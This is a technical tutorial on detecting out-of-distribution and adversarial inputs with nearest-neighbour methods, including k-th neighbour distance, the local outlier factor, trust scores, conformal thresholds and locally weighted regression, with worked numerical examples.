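# Nearest-neighbour and instance-based detection of out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

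## Lazy learners, eager learners and the inputs a detector must catch

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the ones a machine-learning model learned from, so that a person or another program can deal with them instead. A nearest-neighbour detector keeps a stored set of examples (called a "memory bank" or "reference set" in many papers) and measures the distance from each new input, the query, to the closest example. Researchers also use this comparison to look for adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make a model err. The comparison comes from a classifier that dates back to 1951.

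### The k-nearest-neighbour rule

Most people credit Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges with k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classification, as Aha notes in *The Omnipresence of Case-Based Reasoning in Science and Application*. Training consists of storing the examples, each a list of d numbers (its features) with a label. When a query q arrives, the program computes its distance to every stored example x, most often the Euclidean distance

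‖q − x‖ = √[(q₁ − x₁)² + … + (q_d − x_d)²],

takes the k examples with the smallest distances, and returns the label that occurs most often among them.

Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, illustrate the rule with k = 3 and two classes, X and O. One query has three O neighbours and is labelled O. Another has two X neighbours and one O, so the majority vote labels it X. Weighting each vote by the inverse of the distance could change that label to O if the O neighbour is close enough. The label can also depend on k, and Mitchell, in *Instance-Based Learning*, shows a query that is classified as positive with k = 1 and negative with k = 5.

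The rule sets no limit on how far away the neighbours can be. If the first query is moved far off the plot, on the side where the O's lie, its three nearest neighbours are still O's and the vote is still unanimous. Mitchell's diagram of the k = 1 case shows why. The plane is divided into cells, one around each example, with no gaps, so every query falls in one of them, however remote it is. Weighted voting doesn't fix this, because it only ranks the classes against each other. A nearest-neighbour detector keeps the distances the program has already computed, typically the distance r_k from the query to its k-th closest stored example, and treats a large value as grounds for suspicion.

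### Lazy and eager learning

Mitchell calls k-NN a lazy learner because it waits until a query arrives to decide how to generalise. Aha describes a purely lazy program as one that defers all processing, answers queries by combining stored data, and then discards any intermediate results. An eager learner, such as a neural network or decision tree, fits one model to all the training data beforehand and answers every query from that model, so it no longer needs the data.

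The point at which a learner generalises affects what it can represent. Mitchell compares eager and lazy learners that may use only linear functions. The eager learner must fit one linear function to the whole range of inputs before it receives any query. The lazy learner fits a new one to the examples around each query, so it can approximate a curve piece by piece. Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997), in *Locally Weighted Learning*, favoured lazy learning for robots that learn while they operate, because it takes in new data quickly without disrupting what the robot has learned about other situations. For a detector, this means that an operator can add an example or delete a mistaken one, and the change applies to the next query.

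"Lazy" and "local" are separate properties, though they usually occur together. Dietterich, Wettschereck and colleagues, in *Memory-Based Methods for Regression and Classification*, report on an early-1990s workshop where several speakers presented methods that are local but not lazy, such as networks that add up many small bumps, each covering its own region and fixed during training. At the same workshop, Léon Bottou presented a method that combined eager and lazy learning. It used a trained network, the Bell Labs character recogniser LeNet, measured distances between activations in its last hidden layer, and fitted a simple linear classifier to roughly 200 examples around each query. Most modern nearest-neighbour detectors similarly train an encoder (a neural network that turns an input into a vector of features) in advance and make the comparison with the stored set at query time.

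Lazy learning takes more memory and makes queries slower. The comparison below shows this for k-NN and a linear classifier using the same features of CIFAR-100, a dataset in the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) with 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. It assumes that an encoder describes each photograph by 512 numbers, a typical figure, and leaves out the encoder itself, which both methods need.

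| | Lazy: k-NN | Eager: linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training | store the features | fit the weights by optimisation |
| Memory | 50,000 × 512 = 25.6 million numbers | 100 × 512 = 51,200 numbers |
| Work per query | 25.6 million subtractions and squarings | 51,200 multiplications |
| A new example | append it | refit the model |

The lazy learner needs 500 times as much memory and about 500 times as much work per query. Cunningham and Delany give the query time of plain k-NN as O(dn), proportional to the number of features d times the number of examples n. Aha wrote in the late 1990s that few machine-learning researchers worked with purely lazy algorithms, because such algorithms used more memory and processor time than necessary. The ratio overstates the practical difference, though, because a modern image encoder performs billions of operations on each picture, and searching a stored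 set of this size often takes less computation than the encoding.

### Why a classifier needs a separate detector

Like the k-NN vote, a typical neural classifier has no way to answer "none of these". It ends in a softmax, a function that turns one raw score per class into positive numbers that add up to one. If the classifier is trained on cats and dogs and then shown a tractor, the two numbers still add up to one, with no share left for "neither". Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem to the closed-set assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. When this assumption fails, the classifier still returns one of its own labels, and its confidence can be misleading.

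Designers usually put a detector beside the classifier instead of adding a class for "none of these", because that class would need training examples of everything else in the world. Salehi and colleagues point out that nobody can model all possible unknown distributions. The detector computes a suspicion score s(q), and the system acts on the classifier's answer only if s(q) is at or below a threshold τ.

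### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution that the stored set represents, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. This definition is too loose for testing because any two collections of photographs differ somehow, so image benchmarks usually define an OOD input as one whose class is absent from training. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers for OOD detection, calls the appearance of new classes semantic shift. It distinguishes this from covariate shift, in which known classes look different because of lighting, style or image quality. The correct label for a given input stays the same under covariate shift. For the pet classifier, a tractor is an example of semantic shift and a charcoal drawing of a dog is an example of covariate shift.

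Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. When *OpenOOD* uses CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as ID, its near-OOD inputs come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain similar photographs of other things. Its far-OOD inputs are handwritten digits from MNIST, pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST, textures, and scenes from Places365, excluding 1,305 images whose content overlapped with the ID classes. The labels "near" and "far" depend on the ID dataset, so FashionMNIST is far-OOD for CIFAR-10 but near-OOD for MNIST, whose background style it shares.

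Researchers disagree on whether covariate-shifted inputs should count as ID or OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that earlier work either left them out of the test or counted them as OOD. They objected that the whole aim of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training distribution, and so count these inputs as ID. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces the practice of counting them as OOD to Generalized ODIN, a 2020 method, and describes a further option, failure detection, in which a shifted input counts as ID only when the classifier labels it correctly. Each option has merits; counting them as OOD, for instance, could tell a hospital that its scanner has changed even if the diagnoses remain accurate. From here on, a covariate-shifted input of a known class counts as ID, except where a named study counts it differently.

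### Three detection tasks

An adversarial example usually isn't OOD in this sense. A photograph of a dog with faint noise added to make the classifier label it "cat" still shows a dog, and dogs are a training class. People nevertheless use "detection" for three different tasks.

A detector's simplest task is to flag natural out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For example, a photograph of a tractor might reach a pet classifier by accident, without anyone having chosen it with the detector in mind.

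Adversarial examples are inputs that somebody has optimised to fool the classifier. The easier test of a detector uses an oblivious attacker, one who does not take the detector into account. The alteration may leave traces in the features, which the attacker does not try to remove.

Resisting an adaptive attacker is harder. An adaptive attacker knows of the detector and optimises against it as well as against the classifier. The goal may be a misclassified dog that the detector accepts, or a tractor that passes for a pet. Say the attacker may add any change δ of size at most ε to an OOD input x. A test on natural inputs measures how often

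s(x) ≤ τ,

whereas the adaptive attacker succeeds whenever

some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives s(x + δ) ≤ τ.

For an adversarial example, the classifier must also err on x + δ. Since the attacker can choose δ = 0, the attack success rate on OOD inputs is at least the detector's natural error rate, but testing on natural inputs gives no upper bound. A detector that catches almost every unaltered tractor may miss every one that an attacker has altered.

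The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* places white-box attackers, who know the system fully, at one end of the knowledge scale and black-box attackers, who have only limited access, at the other. An attacker's place on this scale doesn't determine whether they are adaptive. An attacker who has every weight of the classifier but ignores the detector is oblivious, while one who can only submit inputs and watch which ones the system refuses can be adaptive.

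### Two uses of a stored set

The stored set can hold known good examples or known bad ones. If it holds good examples, the detector flags a query that lies far from them (r_k > τ). If it holds bad examples, such as prompts from past attacks on a chatbot, the detector flags a query that lies close to one of them (r_1 < τ). The first design therefore flags a query unlike anything stored even when it is harmless, while the second misses such a query even when it is an attack.

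A detector built from a set of good examples can catch kinds of bad input that nobody has seen before, and building it requires no bad examples. However, it raises false alarms on legitimate but unusual inputs. It also relies on the set being clean. With k = 1, a single bad example left in the set makes all the inputs near it look safe. Salehi and colleagues distinguish novelty detection, which starts from entirely normal data, from anomaly detection, which allows for some abnormal examples in unfiltered data.

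A detector that stores bad examples doesn't flag harmless oddities, but it misses any attack unlike the recorded ones. Its decisions are easier to explain. Aha counts explanation by precedent among the benefits of lazy methods, since the program can display the case it retrieved, and "this closely matches a known attack" tells a reviewer more than "nothing in memory looks like this". Such a detector also looks easier to evade, because the attacker only has to move the input's features away from the stored points, and a space of several hundred dimensions offers many directions. To pass a detector that stores good examples, the attacker has to move the features close to those examples. That sounds much harder, but the difficulty depends on how far a small change to the input can move the features.

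### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A detector's score may run in either direction, as *COOkeD* notes; here a higher score always means more suspicion. Suppose a detector scores 20 ID photographs and 5 OOD ones (the numbers are invented):

- ID: 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19, and one oddity at 30
- OOD: 10.5, 18.5, 25, 35, 40

A threshold of 19 accepts 19 of the 20 ID photographs, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five OOD photographs, those at 10.5 and 18.5. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so here it is 40%. A lower FPR95 is better. An operator can set this threshold without OOD examples, which helps because the operator rarely knows what the OOD inputs will be.

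AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs to compare. The OOD photograph at 10.5 outscores 10 ID photographs, the one at 18.5 outscores 18, the one at 25 outscores 19, and the last two outscore all 20. That makes 87 pairs out of 100, an AUROC of 87%, where 50% is chance. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the benchmark's later edition, reports both, describing AUROC as independent of any threshold and FPR95 as performance at a specific one. The two can change differently. Raising the OOD score of 18.5 to 19.5 increases AUROC slightly, to 88%, and halves FPR95 to 20%. Lowering the score of 10.5 to 1.5 instead reduces AUROC to 78% and leaves FPR95 at 40%.

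FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, and papers differ on which class they call positive. If ID is positive, a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, as in the calculation above. If OOD is positive, the detector must flag at least 95% of the OOD photographs, which here means all five. The threshold must then fall to 10, where the detector also flags ten ID photographs, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions if the score's direction flips along with the labels. From here on, ID is the positive class.

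Neither figure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If 10 of every 1,000 inputs were OOD, a detector with the threshold of 19 would catch about 6 of them and raise about 50 false alarms.

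## Scoring an input by the distance to its nearest stored examples

The simplest suspicion score is r_k, the distance from the query's feature vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among those of the stored examples. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) mentions earlier work that ranked database records by this distance to find unusual ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied the score to the features of neural image classifiers, after scaling every feature vector to length 1.

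A common variant is the mean distance to the k nearest examples, (r_1 + … + r_k)/k. The mean and the k-th distance differ most when the stored set contains an example that doesn't belong there. If a query of the same kind is 0.1 away from that bad example and 5 away from all the others, then with k = 2 the k-th distance is 5, the same as it would be without the bad example, while the mean is only 2.55. The choice hardly matters on ordinary benchmarks. Sun and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well on four OOD datasets, and they consider the k-th distance to have the stronger theoretical interpretation.

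Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, tested the mean distance and about twenty other scores for straightening rotated or distorted pictures before classification. Their program searches for the transformation that gives a picture the lowest OOD score, then classifies the result. The best score varied with the dataset but always measured distance. The mean distance worked best on handwritten digits, a per-class version on a wider set of handwritten characters, and distance to class prototypes on sketches. On rotated objects pasted onto new backgrounds, the per-class version raised a classifier's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%, whereas a score computed from the classifier's raw outputs raised it only to 48.3%. Lindner and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an input looks typical. An upside-down handwritten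 6, for example, can get a low score because it looks like a typical 9.

### From distance to density

A large r_k means that stored examples are thin on the ground around the query, and a short derivation makes this exact. Let p(q) be the probability density of ID data at the query. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume c_d r^d, where c_d is the volume of the ball of radius 1 (2 on a line, π in a plane). If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, a random ID example lands there with probability p(q) c_d r^d, so out of n stored examples one expects

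n p(q) c_d r^d

to lie inside. Now let the ball grow until it contains exactly k of them. Its radius is then r_k, and setting the expected number equal to k gives the estimate

p̂(q) = k / (n c_d r_k^d).

Since k, n and c_d are the same for every query, p̂ falls as r_k rises. A detector that flags queries with r_k > τ therefore flags exactly those whose estimated density under the ID data is below k / (n c_d τ^d).

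The estimate p̂ is nearly meaningless in the feature spaces of image encoders, because with d = 512, a 1% increase in r_k divides it by about 160. Queries can still be ranked by p̂, since their order depends only on which r_k is larger.

If k is small, the distance depends on where a few examples happen to lie, but increasing k can make the ball containing the nearest k examples so wide that the density inside it is far from constant.

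### The local outlier factor

A single distance threshold works poorly when some kinds of ID data are much more varied than others. Breunig and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that form a loose cluster of 400 and a tight cluster of 100, plus two outliers. One outlier is far from all the other points and easy to find. The other is just outside the tight cluster, closer to it than the points in the loose cluster are to one another. They show that no single threshold can flag this second outlier without also flagging points in the loose cluster.

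Their remedy, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. They defined it for points already in a dataset, but a detector can compute the density around each stored example in advance and then score each query against these densities in three steps.

First, the detector replaces the plain distance from the query q to each neighbour o with a reachability distance,

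reach(q, o) = max{r_k(o), ‖q − o‖},

where r_k(o) is the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour in the stored set. However close q comes to o, the reachability distance never drops below r_k(o), which smooths out accidents of position.

Next, it computes the local reachability density, the inverse of the mean reachability distance to the k neighbours:

lrd(q) = 1 / mean of reach(q, o).

Finally, it divides the neighbours' mean density by the query's:

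LOF(q) = mean of lrd(o) / lrd(q).

An LOF near 1 means that the query's neighbourhood is about as dense as those of its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means that the query is in a sparser region than they are. Breunig and colleagues prove that if the largest reachability distance in a cluster is 1 + ε times the smallest, points deep inside the cluster have an LOF between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, which is close to 1 when ε is small. A tight but uneven cluster can still produce fairly large values. No universal cut-off exists, because an LOF of 1.1 may be unusual in one dataset while 2 is ordinary in another.

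### A case where the two scores disagree

Suppose the stored set is ten numbers, five close together (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and five spread out (5, 7, 9, 11, 13). The detector uses k = 2 to score two queries, 1 and 8.

The two stored points nearest to 1 are 0.4 and 0.3, at distances of 0.6 and 0.7. The two nearest to 8 are 7 and 9, both at distance 1. The query 8 is therefore more unusual than 1 by the k-th distance.

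For the LOF of the query at 1, the reachability distances are also 0.6 and 0.7, because the points 0.4 and 0.3 have second neighbours much closer than that. Their mean is 0.65, so the local density of the query is 1/0.65, or 1.54. The points 0.4 and 0.3 each have a mean reachability distance of 0.15, so their density is 6.67. The LOF is their density divided by the query's, 6.67/1.54, or 4.33.

For the query 8, the second neighbours of 7 and 9 are each 2 away, so both reachability distances rise from 1 to 2 and the query's density is 0.5. The density of 9 is also 0.5. The density of 7 is only 0.33, because one of its neighbours, 5, is at the edge of the group and has a second neighbour 4 away. The mean of 0.5 and 0.33 is 0.42, and dividing it by the query's density of 0.5 gives 0.83.

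| | Query 1 | Query 8 |
|---|---|---|
| k-th distance, r_2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Mean distance | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Density estimate, p̂ | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| LOF | 4.33 | 0.83 |

The order reverses because r_k uses the same distance scale everywhere, while LOF compares each query's distances with the spacing of the data near it. A gap of 0.6 would be small in the sparse group, where the spacing is 2, but it is six times the spacing of the dense group, which 1 would have to belong to. The number 8 lies between two members of the sparse group, where wide gaps are normal.

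The k-th distance and LOF disagree partly because the stored set is small. The density formula assumes that data are spread evenly through the ball around the query, but the ball around 1 runs from 0.3 to 1.7 and both of its stored points are at the left end. If each group had 50 evenly spaced points over the same range, r_2 would be about 0.61 for the query 1 and 0.10 for the query 8, and the k-th distance would agree with LOF.

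LOF tolerates larger distances in sparse regions, so a few bad examples scattered through the stored set can make a query among them look ordinary. It can also give very high scores to queries near duplicates. Breunig and colleagues point out that a point with at least k exact copies has infinite density, and a slightly different query beside it would get an infinite LOF. A stored set with many frames from one video could come close to this. On one set of CIFAR-10 features, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 40% for LOF and 11% for the k-th distance. The encoder had learned to group each class tightly, which perhaps left few differences in density for LOF to correct.

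### The trust score

Neither r_k nor LOF takes any notice of the label that the classifier has chosen. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, bring it in with a ratio that they call the trust score:

trust(q) = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class.

Suppose a photograph is at distance 2 from the nearest stored cat and distance 4 from the nearest stored dog. If the classifier predicts "cat", the trust score is 4/2 = 2. If it predicts "dog", the score is 2/4 = 0.5, and a score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. A low trust score is therefore suspicious, whereas the other scores here are suspicious when they are high.

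One mislabelled example could make this score misleading. If a dog is stored among the cats, a similar dog misclassified as a cat will be very close to the "cat" class and get a high score. Jiang and colleagues therefore clean each class first. They compute r_k for each example relative to the others in its class, then drop the fraction α with the largest values. They used k = 10 and chose α by cross-validation, but skipped the cleaning on larger datasets and still report reasonable results.

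Jiang and colleagues also prove a guarantee about agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always returns the most probable label for an input. The guarantee assumes that whenever an input is closer, by some margin, to the dense region of one class than to that of another, the first class is also the more probable. Under this assumption, a high trust score means that the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal one, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. Where two classes overlap, however, even the Bayes-optimal classifier is often wrong, so a high score can accompany an error. They therefore claim to predict unreasonable decisions, which is a weaker claim than predicting mistakes. In their experiments, the score identified correct answers better than the classifier's own confidence did in feature spaces of low and medium dimension, but it performed less well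 in high-dimensional spaces.

The trust score is a poor detector of far-OOD inputs on its own. A dog near the border between the classes might be 5 from the predicted class and 6 from the other, which gives a score of 1.2. A tractor at distances of 50 and 60 gets the same score. As a query moves away from all the stored examples, both distances grow while the difference between them stays bounded, so their ratio approaches 1. In Lindner and colleagues' comparison, the trust score didn't come first on any of the four datasets for which they name a winner.

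### Choosing k without OOD examples

A k above 1 protects against a single stray example, but too large a k can make a typical input look unusual. Suppose k = 6 for the ten stored numbers. A query of 0.2 is in the middle of the dense group, but that group has only five members, so the query's sixth neighbour is 5, at a distance of 4.8. A query of 2.7, in the empty gap between the groups, has an r_6 of 2.7. The detector would therefore score the typical query as more unusual than the one in the gap. The same error can occur for any class with fewer than k stored examples.

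A sensible k also depends on the size of the stored set. For a given density, the formula for p̂ makes r_k a function of k/n, so an operator who stores a tenth of the data should also divide k by ten. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Sun and colleagues found that the best k was 1,000 with the full training set and 10 with a random 1% of it. No single value of k/n suits every dataset. They chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, although both have 50,000 training images.

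Ideally, an operator would choose k by testing several values on real OOD inputs, but these are usually unavailable. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, make substitutes from the training data. They remove some classes at random, train a new network on the rest, and treat the removed classes as OOD. They repeat this with different classes and pick the k, between 1 and 500, that on average best separates the removed classes from the remaining ones. The detector then uses this k with the original network. For comparison, they also tune k on images of random noise and on adversarially altered training images.

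The method used to choose k made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the AUROC was 89.60% after tuning on removed classes and 89.55% after tuning on either noise or altered images. On ImageNet, the method could matter a great deal. With a ResNet-50 network and wildlife photographs as the OOD data, tuning on noise gave an AUROC of 63.8%, compared with 86.4% for altered images and 86.0% for removed classes. This is probably because noise lies so far from any photograph that nearly every k separates the two, so noise gives no basis for choosing k. With MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, all three methods gave between 62% and 64%, so a careful choice of k can't make up for features that don't separate the inputs.

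Removing classes worked about as well as tuning on real OOD photographs. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it gave an average AUROC of 71.5% on near-OOD data and 89.9% on far-OOD data, while the tuning photographs supplied with *OpenOOD* gave 71.1% and 90.2%. But it requires extra training. Mondal and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 50 splits of CIFAR-10. That seems like a lot of work for a modest return when the detector has only k to tune, unless the alternative is tuning on noise.

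### Setting the threshold

The usual threshold is a quantile of ID scores, such as the 95% point used for FPR95. The ID examples used to set it should not be in the stored set, because each one's nearest neighbour would then be itself, at distance zero. The encoder should not have been trained on them either, since training tends to pull the features of training examples unusually close together.

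With few examples, a threshold set at a quantile can give noticeably more false alarms than the quantile implies. In the earlier example, the threshold was the second-highest score among 20 ID photographs, which would imply a false-alarm rate of 5%. But if a new ID photograph is equally likely to take any rank among the 21, its chance of scoring above that threshold is 2/21, or 9.5%.

A conformal p-value builds this correction in. The operator keeps the scores of N ID examples, called calibration scores, and computes for each query

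p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s(q)) / (N + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are larger than the query's score and none are equal to it, then p = (1 + 4)/1000 = 0.005. The operator picks a tolerable false-alarm rate α and flags the query if p ≤ α. The operator would therefore flag this query at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.001.

The guarantee assumes that the N + 1 scores are exchangeable when the query is ID, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The query's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance that it is among the five largest is 5 in 1,000. In general, an ID query gets p ≤ α with probability at most α. This holds even for small N, and regardless of the shape of the data, the quality of the encoder or the accuracy of p̂. However, when N is below 19,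 p can't fall as low as 0.05, so a detector with α = 0.05 never flags anything.

Exchangeability leaves a good deal open:

- It doesn't ensure that the detector catches anything. A score drawn at random, without looking at the input, also gives valid p-values.
- The rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With independent scores, N = 999 and α = 0.05, the actual false-alarm rate of one particular set will usually lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%.
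- It is also an average over ID inputs. If one breed makes up 2% of the photographs and the detector flags every one, the overall rate can still be 5%.
- A p-value of 0.005 isn't a 0.5% chance that the query is ID. That chance depends on how common OOD inputs are and what scores they get. Among 100,000 ID queries, about 500 will have a p-value this low.

The guarantee also lapses once the ID data drift away from the calibration examples, a problem that belongs with distribution shift.

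### When neighbour distance approaches the optimal test

If the ID density p_in and the OOD density p_out were both known, the test that catches the most OOD inputs at a given false-alarm rate would flag those with the largest ratio p_out/p_in, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A nearest-neighbour detector estimates only p_in. Its ranking matches the optimal one if p_out is the same everywhere, since the ratio is then largest where p_in is smallest.

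Sun and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that a fraction ε of incoming queries is OOD, and that OOD inputs are spread evenly, with density c₀, over the region where the ID density is below some level c₁. Inside the denser region there are none. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a query is ID is

(1 − ε) p_in / [(1 − ε) p_in + ε p_out].

An optimal detector accepts the query if this probability is at least some chosen β. Where p_out = c₀, that condition rearranges to

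p_in ≥ β ε c₀ / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)].

With β = 0.5 and one query in 100 being OOD, for instance, the detector should reject a query only where the ID density is below c₀/99. Replacing p_in with the nearest-neighbour estimate and solving for the distance gives the rule r_k ≤ τ, with

τ = { (1 − β)(1 − ε) k / [β ε c n c₀] }^(1/(d−1)).

The exponent contains d − 1 instead of d because unit-length feature vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it. The matching volume constant is c, and the level c₁ equals the cut-off on p_in. By the theorem, which is an exact algebraic result, thresholding r_k at this τ gives the same decisions as the Bayes rule with estimated densities. An operator can't compute τ from the theorem because ε and c₀ are unknown, but can still use the same form of rule with τ set to a quantile of ID scores.

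The theorem's usefulness depends mostly on its assumption that OOD inputs are spread evenly, which excludes the hardest cases. If an encoder trained on cats and dogs places foxes among the dogs, p_out is high in a region where p_in is also high, and no distance threshold can reject the foxes without also rejecting dogs. Whether inputs are spread evenly also depends on the encoder, since another encoder may stretch some regions and squeeze others. Sun and colleagues say their experiments only approximate the assumption, using a varied but finite collection of datasets. An adaptive attacker deliberately violates it by choosing inputs with a small r_k.

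The estimated density also has to approach the true one. Sun and colleagues borrow a bound from earlier work in which the expected error shrinks with the sum of two terms,

(k/n)^(1/(d−1)) + √(1/k).

Both terms vanish if k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero, but the first barely shrinks at realistic sizes. With d = 512, n = 50,000 and k = 50, it equals 0.987, and halving it would take about 2⁵¹¹ times as many stored examples.

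High dimension may be less of a problem in practice because features don't fill the space. Jiang and colleagues prove similar bounds for the step that cleans each class, and show that when data lie on a smooth surface of lower dimension, the surface's dimension replaces that of the whole space in the error rate. The method doesn't need to be given that dimension, and the result still holds when some of the data is noise scattered off the surface. On a ten-dimensional surface, the first term in the sum above would be (0.001)^(1/10), or about 0.5. It would still shrink slowly, since halving it would take about 1,000 times as many stored examples. But a detector can work with less data than the bound requires, because it only has to rank queries correctly around one threshold, not estimate density accurately everywhere.

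## What locally weighted models reveal about a lack of nearby data

The k-th neighbour distance uses only the stored inputs. If each stored example also has a numerical output, such as where a ball went after a robot hit it, a lazy learner can predict the output for a query, and the same calculation shows how much nearby data supports the prediction. The standard method is locally weighted regression, which Atkeson and colleagues surveyed in 1997.

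### Fitting a line for one query

A kernel gives each stored input x_i a weight that falls with its distance from the query. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

w_i = exp(−‖q − x_i‖² / 2h²),

where h is the bandwidth. The weight is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at distance h and 0.01 at distance 3h. The program then looks for the linear function with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors,

Σ w_i (y_i − x_iᵀβ)²,

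where y_i is the stored output, β holds the function's coefficients, and each x_i has an extra 1 appended to allow for an intercept. The solution is

β = (XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀWy.

X has one row per stored input, W is a diagonal matrix of the weights, and y lists the outputs. The prediction is qᵀβ, and the program discards β before the next query. A simpler version fits a constant instead of a line, so the prediction is a weighted average, Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i.

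With a small bandwidth h, the fit follows the noise in a few nearby outputs, while with a very large h, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes ordinary global regression. Atkeson and colleagues point out that a fixed h gives unstable predictions where data are sparse. If the kernel drops to exactly zero at some distance, there may be no data within reach, and the prediction is then undefined. Many programs avoid this by setting h to r_k, the distance to the k-th nearest example, so that the kernel widens until it takes in enough examples. This helps prediction, but it removes the undefined result that would have been a useful warning of a lack of nearby data.

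### A remote query with an ordinary-looking answer

Suppose the stored inputs are 1, 2 and 3, with outputs 10, 14 and 12, and the bandwidth h is 1. For a query at 2, the weights are 0.61, 1 and 0.61, for a total of 2.21. For a query at 6, the nearest stored input is three bandwidths away and the total is only 0.011.

| | Query 2 | Query 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight, T | 2.21 | 0.011 |
| Largest share of the weight | 45% | 97% |
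| Prediction, weighted average | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| Prediction, local line | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Distance from weighted mean, in standard deviations | 0 | 17.6 |
| Leverage | 0.45 | 27,000 |

Neither prediction at 6 looks odd. The weighted average divides by T, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter, and the point 3 gets 97% of the weight just because it is less distant than the other two. Locally weighted projection regression, the method of Vijayakumar, D'Souza and Schaal (2005) in *Incremental Online Learning in High Dimensions*, has the same weakness. It keeps a collection of local linear models instead of the data, but its output is also a weighted mean divided by the total weight. A user therefore needs the predictive variance, which the paper derives separately, to tell whether a prediction is supported by nearby data.

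The simplest safeguard is to report the total weight T with the prediction and flag the query if T is too low. This only works with a fixed bandwidth h. If h is instead the distance to the second neighbour, it rises from 1 at the query 2 to 4 at the query 6, but T only falls from 2.21 to 1.82. The detector therefore has to use h itself, which is the same as r_k.

Leverage also takes account of where the neighbours lie. For a line in one dimension it is

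qᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹q = [1 + (q − m)²/v] / T,

where m and v are the weighted mean and variance of the stored inputs. At 6, m is 2.97 and v is 0.03, so the query is 17.6 standard deviations from the centre of its own neighbours. Leverage can be high even when T isn't low. If a hundred stored inputs are bunched together on one side of a query, the total weight may be ample, but the line still has to extrapolate.

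### Variance and what it leaves out

Every prediction from a local line is a weighted sum of the stored outputs, ŷ = Σ a_i y_i, although some of the coefficients a_i may be negative. At the query 6 they are −0.07, −2.87 and 3.93. If each output has independent noise with variance σ², Atkeson and colleagues give the variance of the error in predicting a new output as

σ² (1 + Σ a_i²).

The sum Σ a_i² is 0.35 for a query at 2 and 23.7 for a query at 6. It depends only on the inputs, so for a given σ² the width of the interval around a prediction shows how well the data cover that region, whatever the outputs are. For the weighted average, however, the sum cannot exceed 1, because the coefficients are positive and add up to 1. A query far from the data therefore gets an interval no wider than that of a query whose prediction copies a single neighbour.

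Schaal and Atkeson's *Assessing the Quality of Learned Local Models* uses leverage instead of Σ a_i². This in effect treats remote examples as noisier than near ones and widens the interval much more when T is small.

σ² also has to be estimated from the data, and a careless estimate can make a prediction far from the data look more reliable than one close to it. One estimate divides the weighted sum of squared errors by T. At the query 6, the line runs almost exactly through the points 2 and 3, and the point 1 has too little weight to matter, so the estimated σ² is 0.011, compared with 2.2 at the query 2. The predicted standard deviation is then 0.5 at 6 and 1.7 at 2. Atkeson and colleagues also give a corrected estimate, which subtracts a local count of fitted parameters from T before dividing. With this correction, σ² is 6 at both queries, and the standard deviation is 12.2 at the query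 6 and 2.9 at the query 2.

Even a good variance estimate leaves out bias, which here is the error from fitting a line to a curve. Suppose the true relation is y = x², so the stored outputs are 1, 4 and 9. The local line predicts 23.9 at the query 6, but the true value is 36. The corrected formula gives a standard deviation of 4.1, so the prediction is off by about three standard deviations. The bias depends on how sharply the function curves near the query, which can't be measured without data there.

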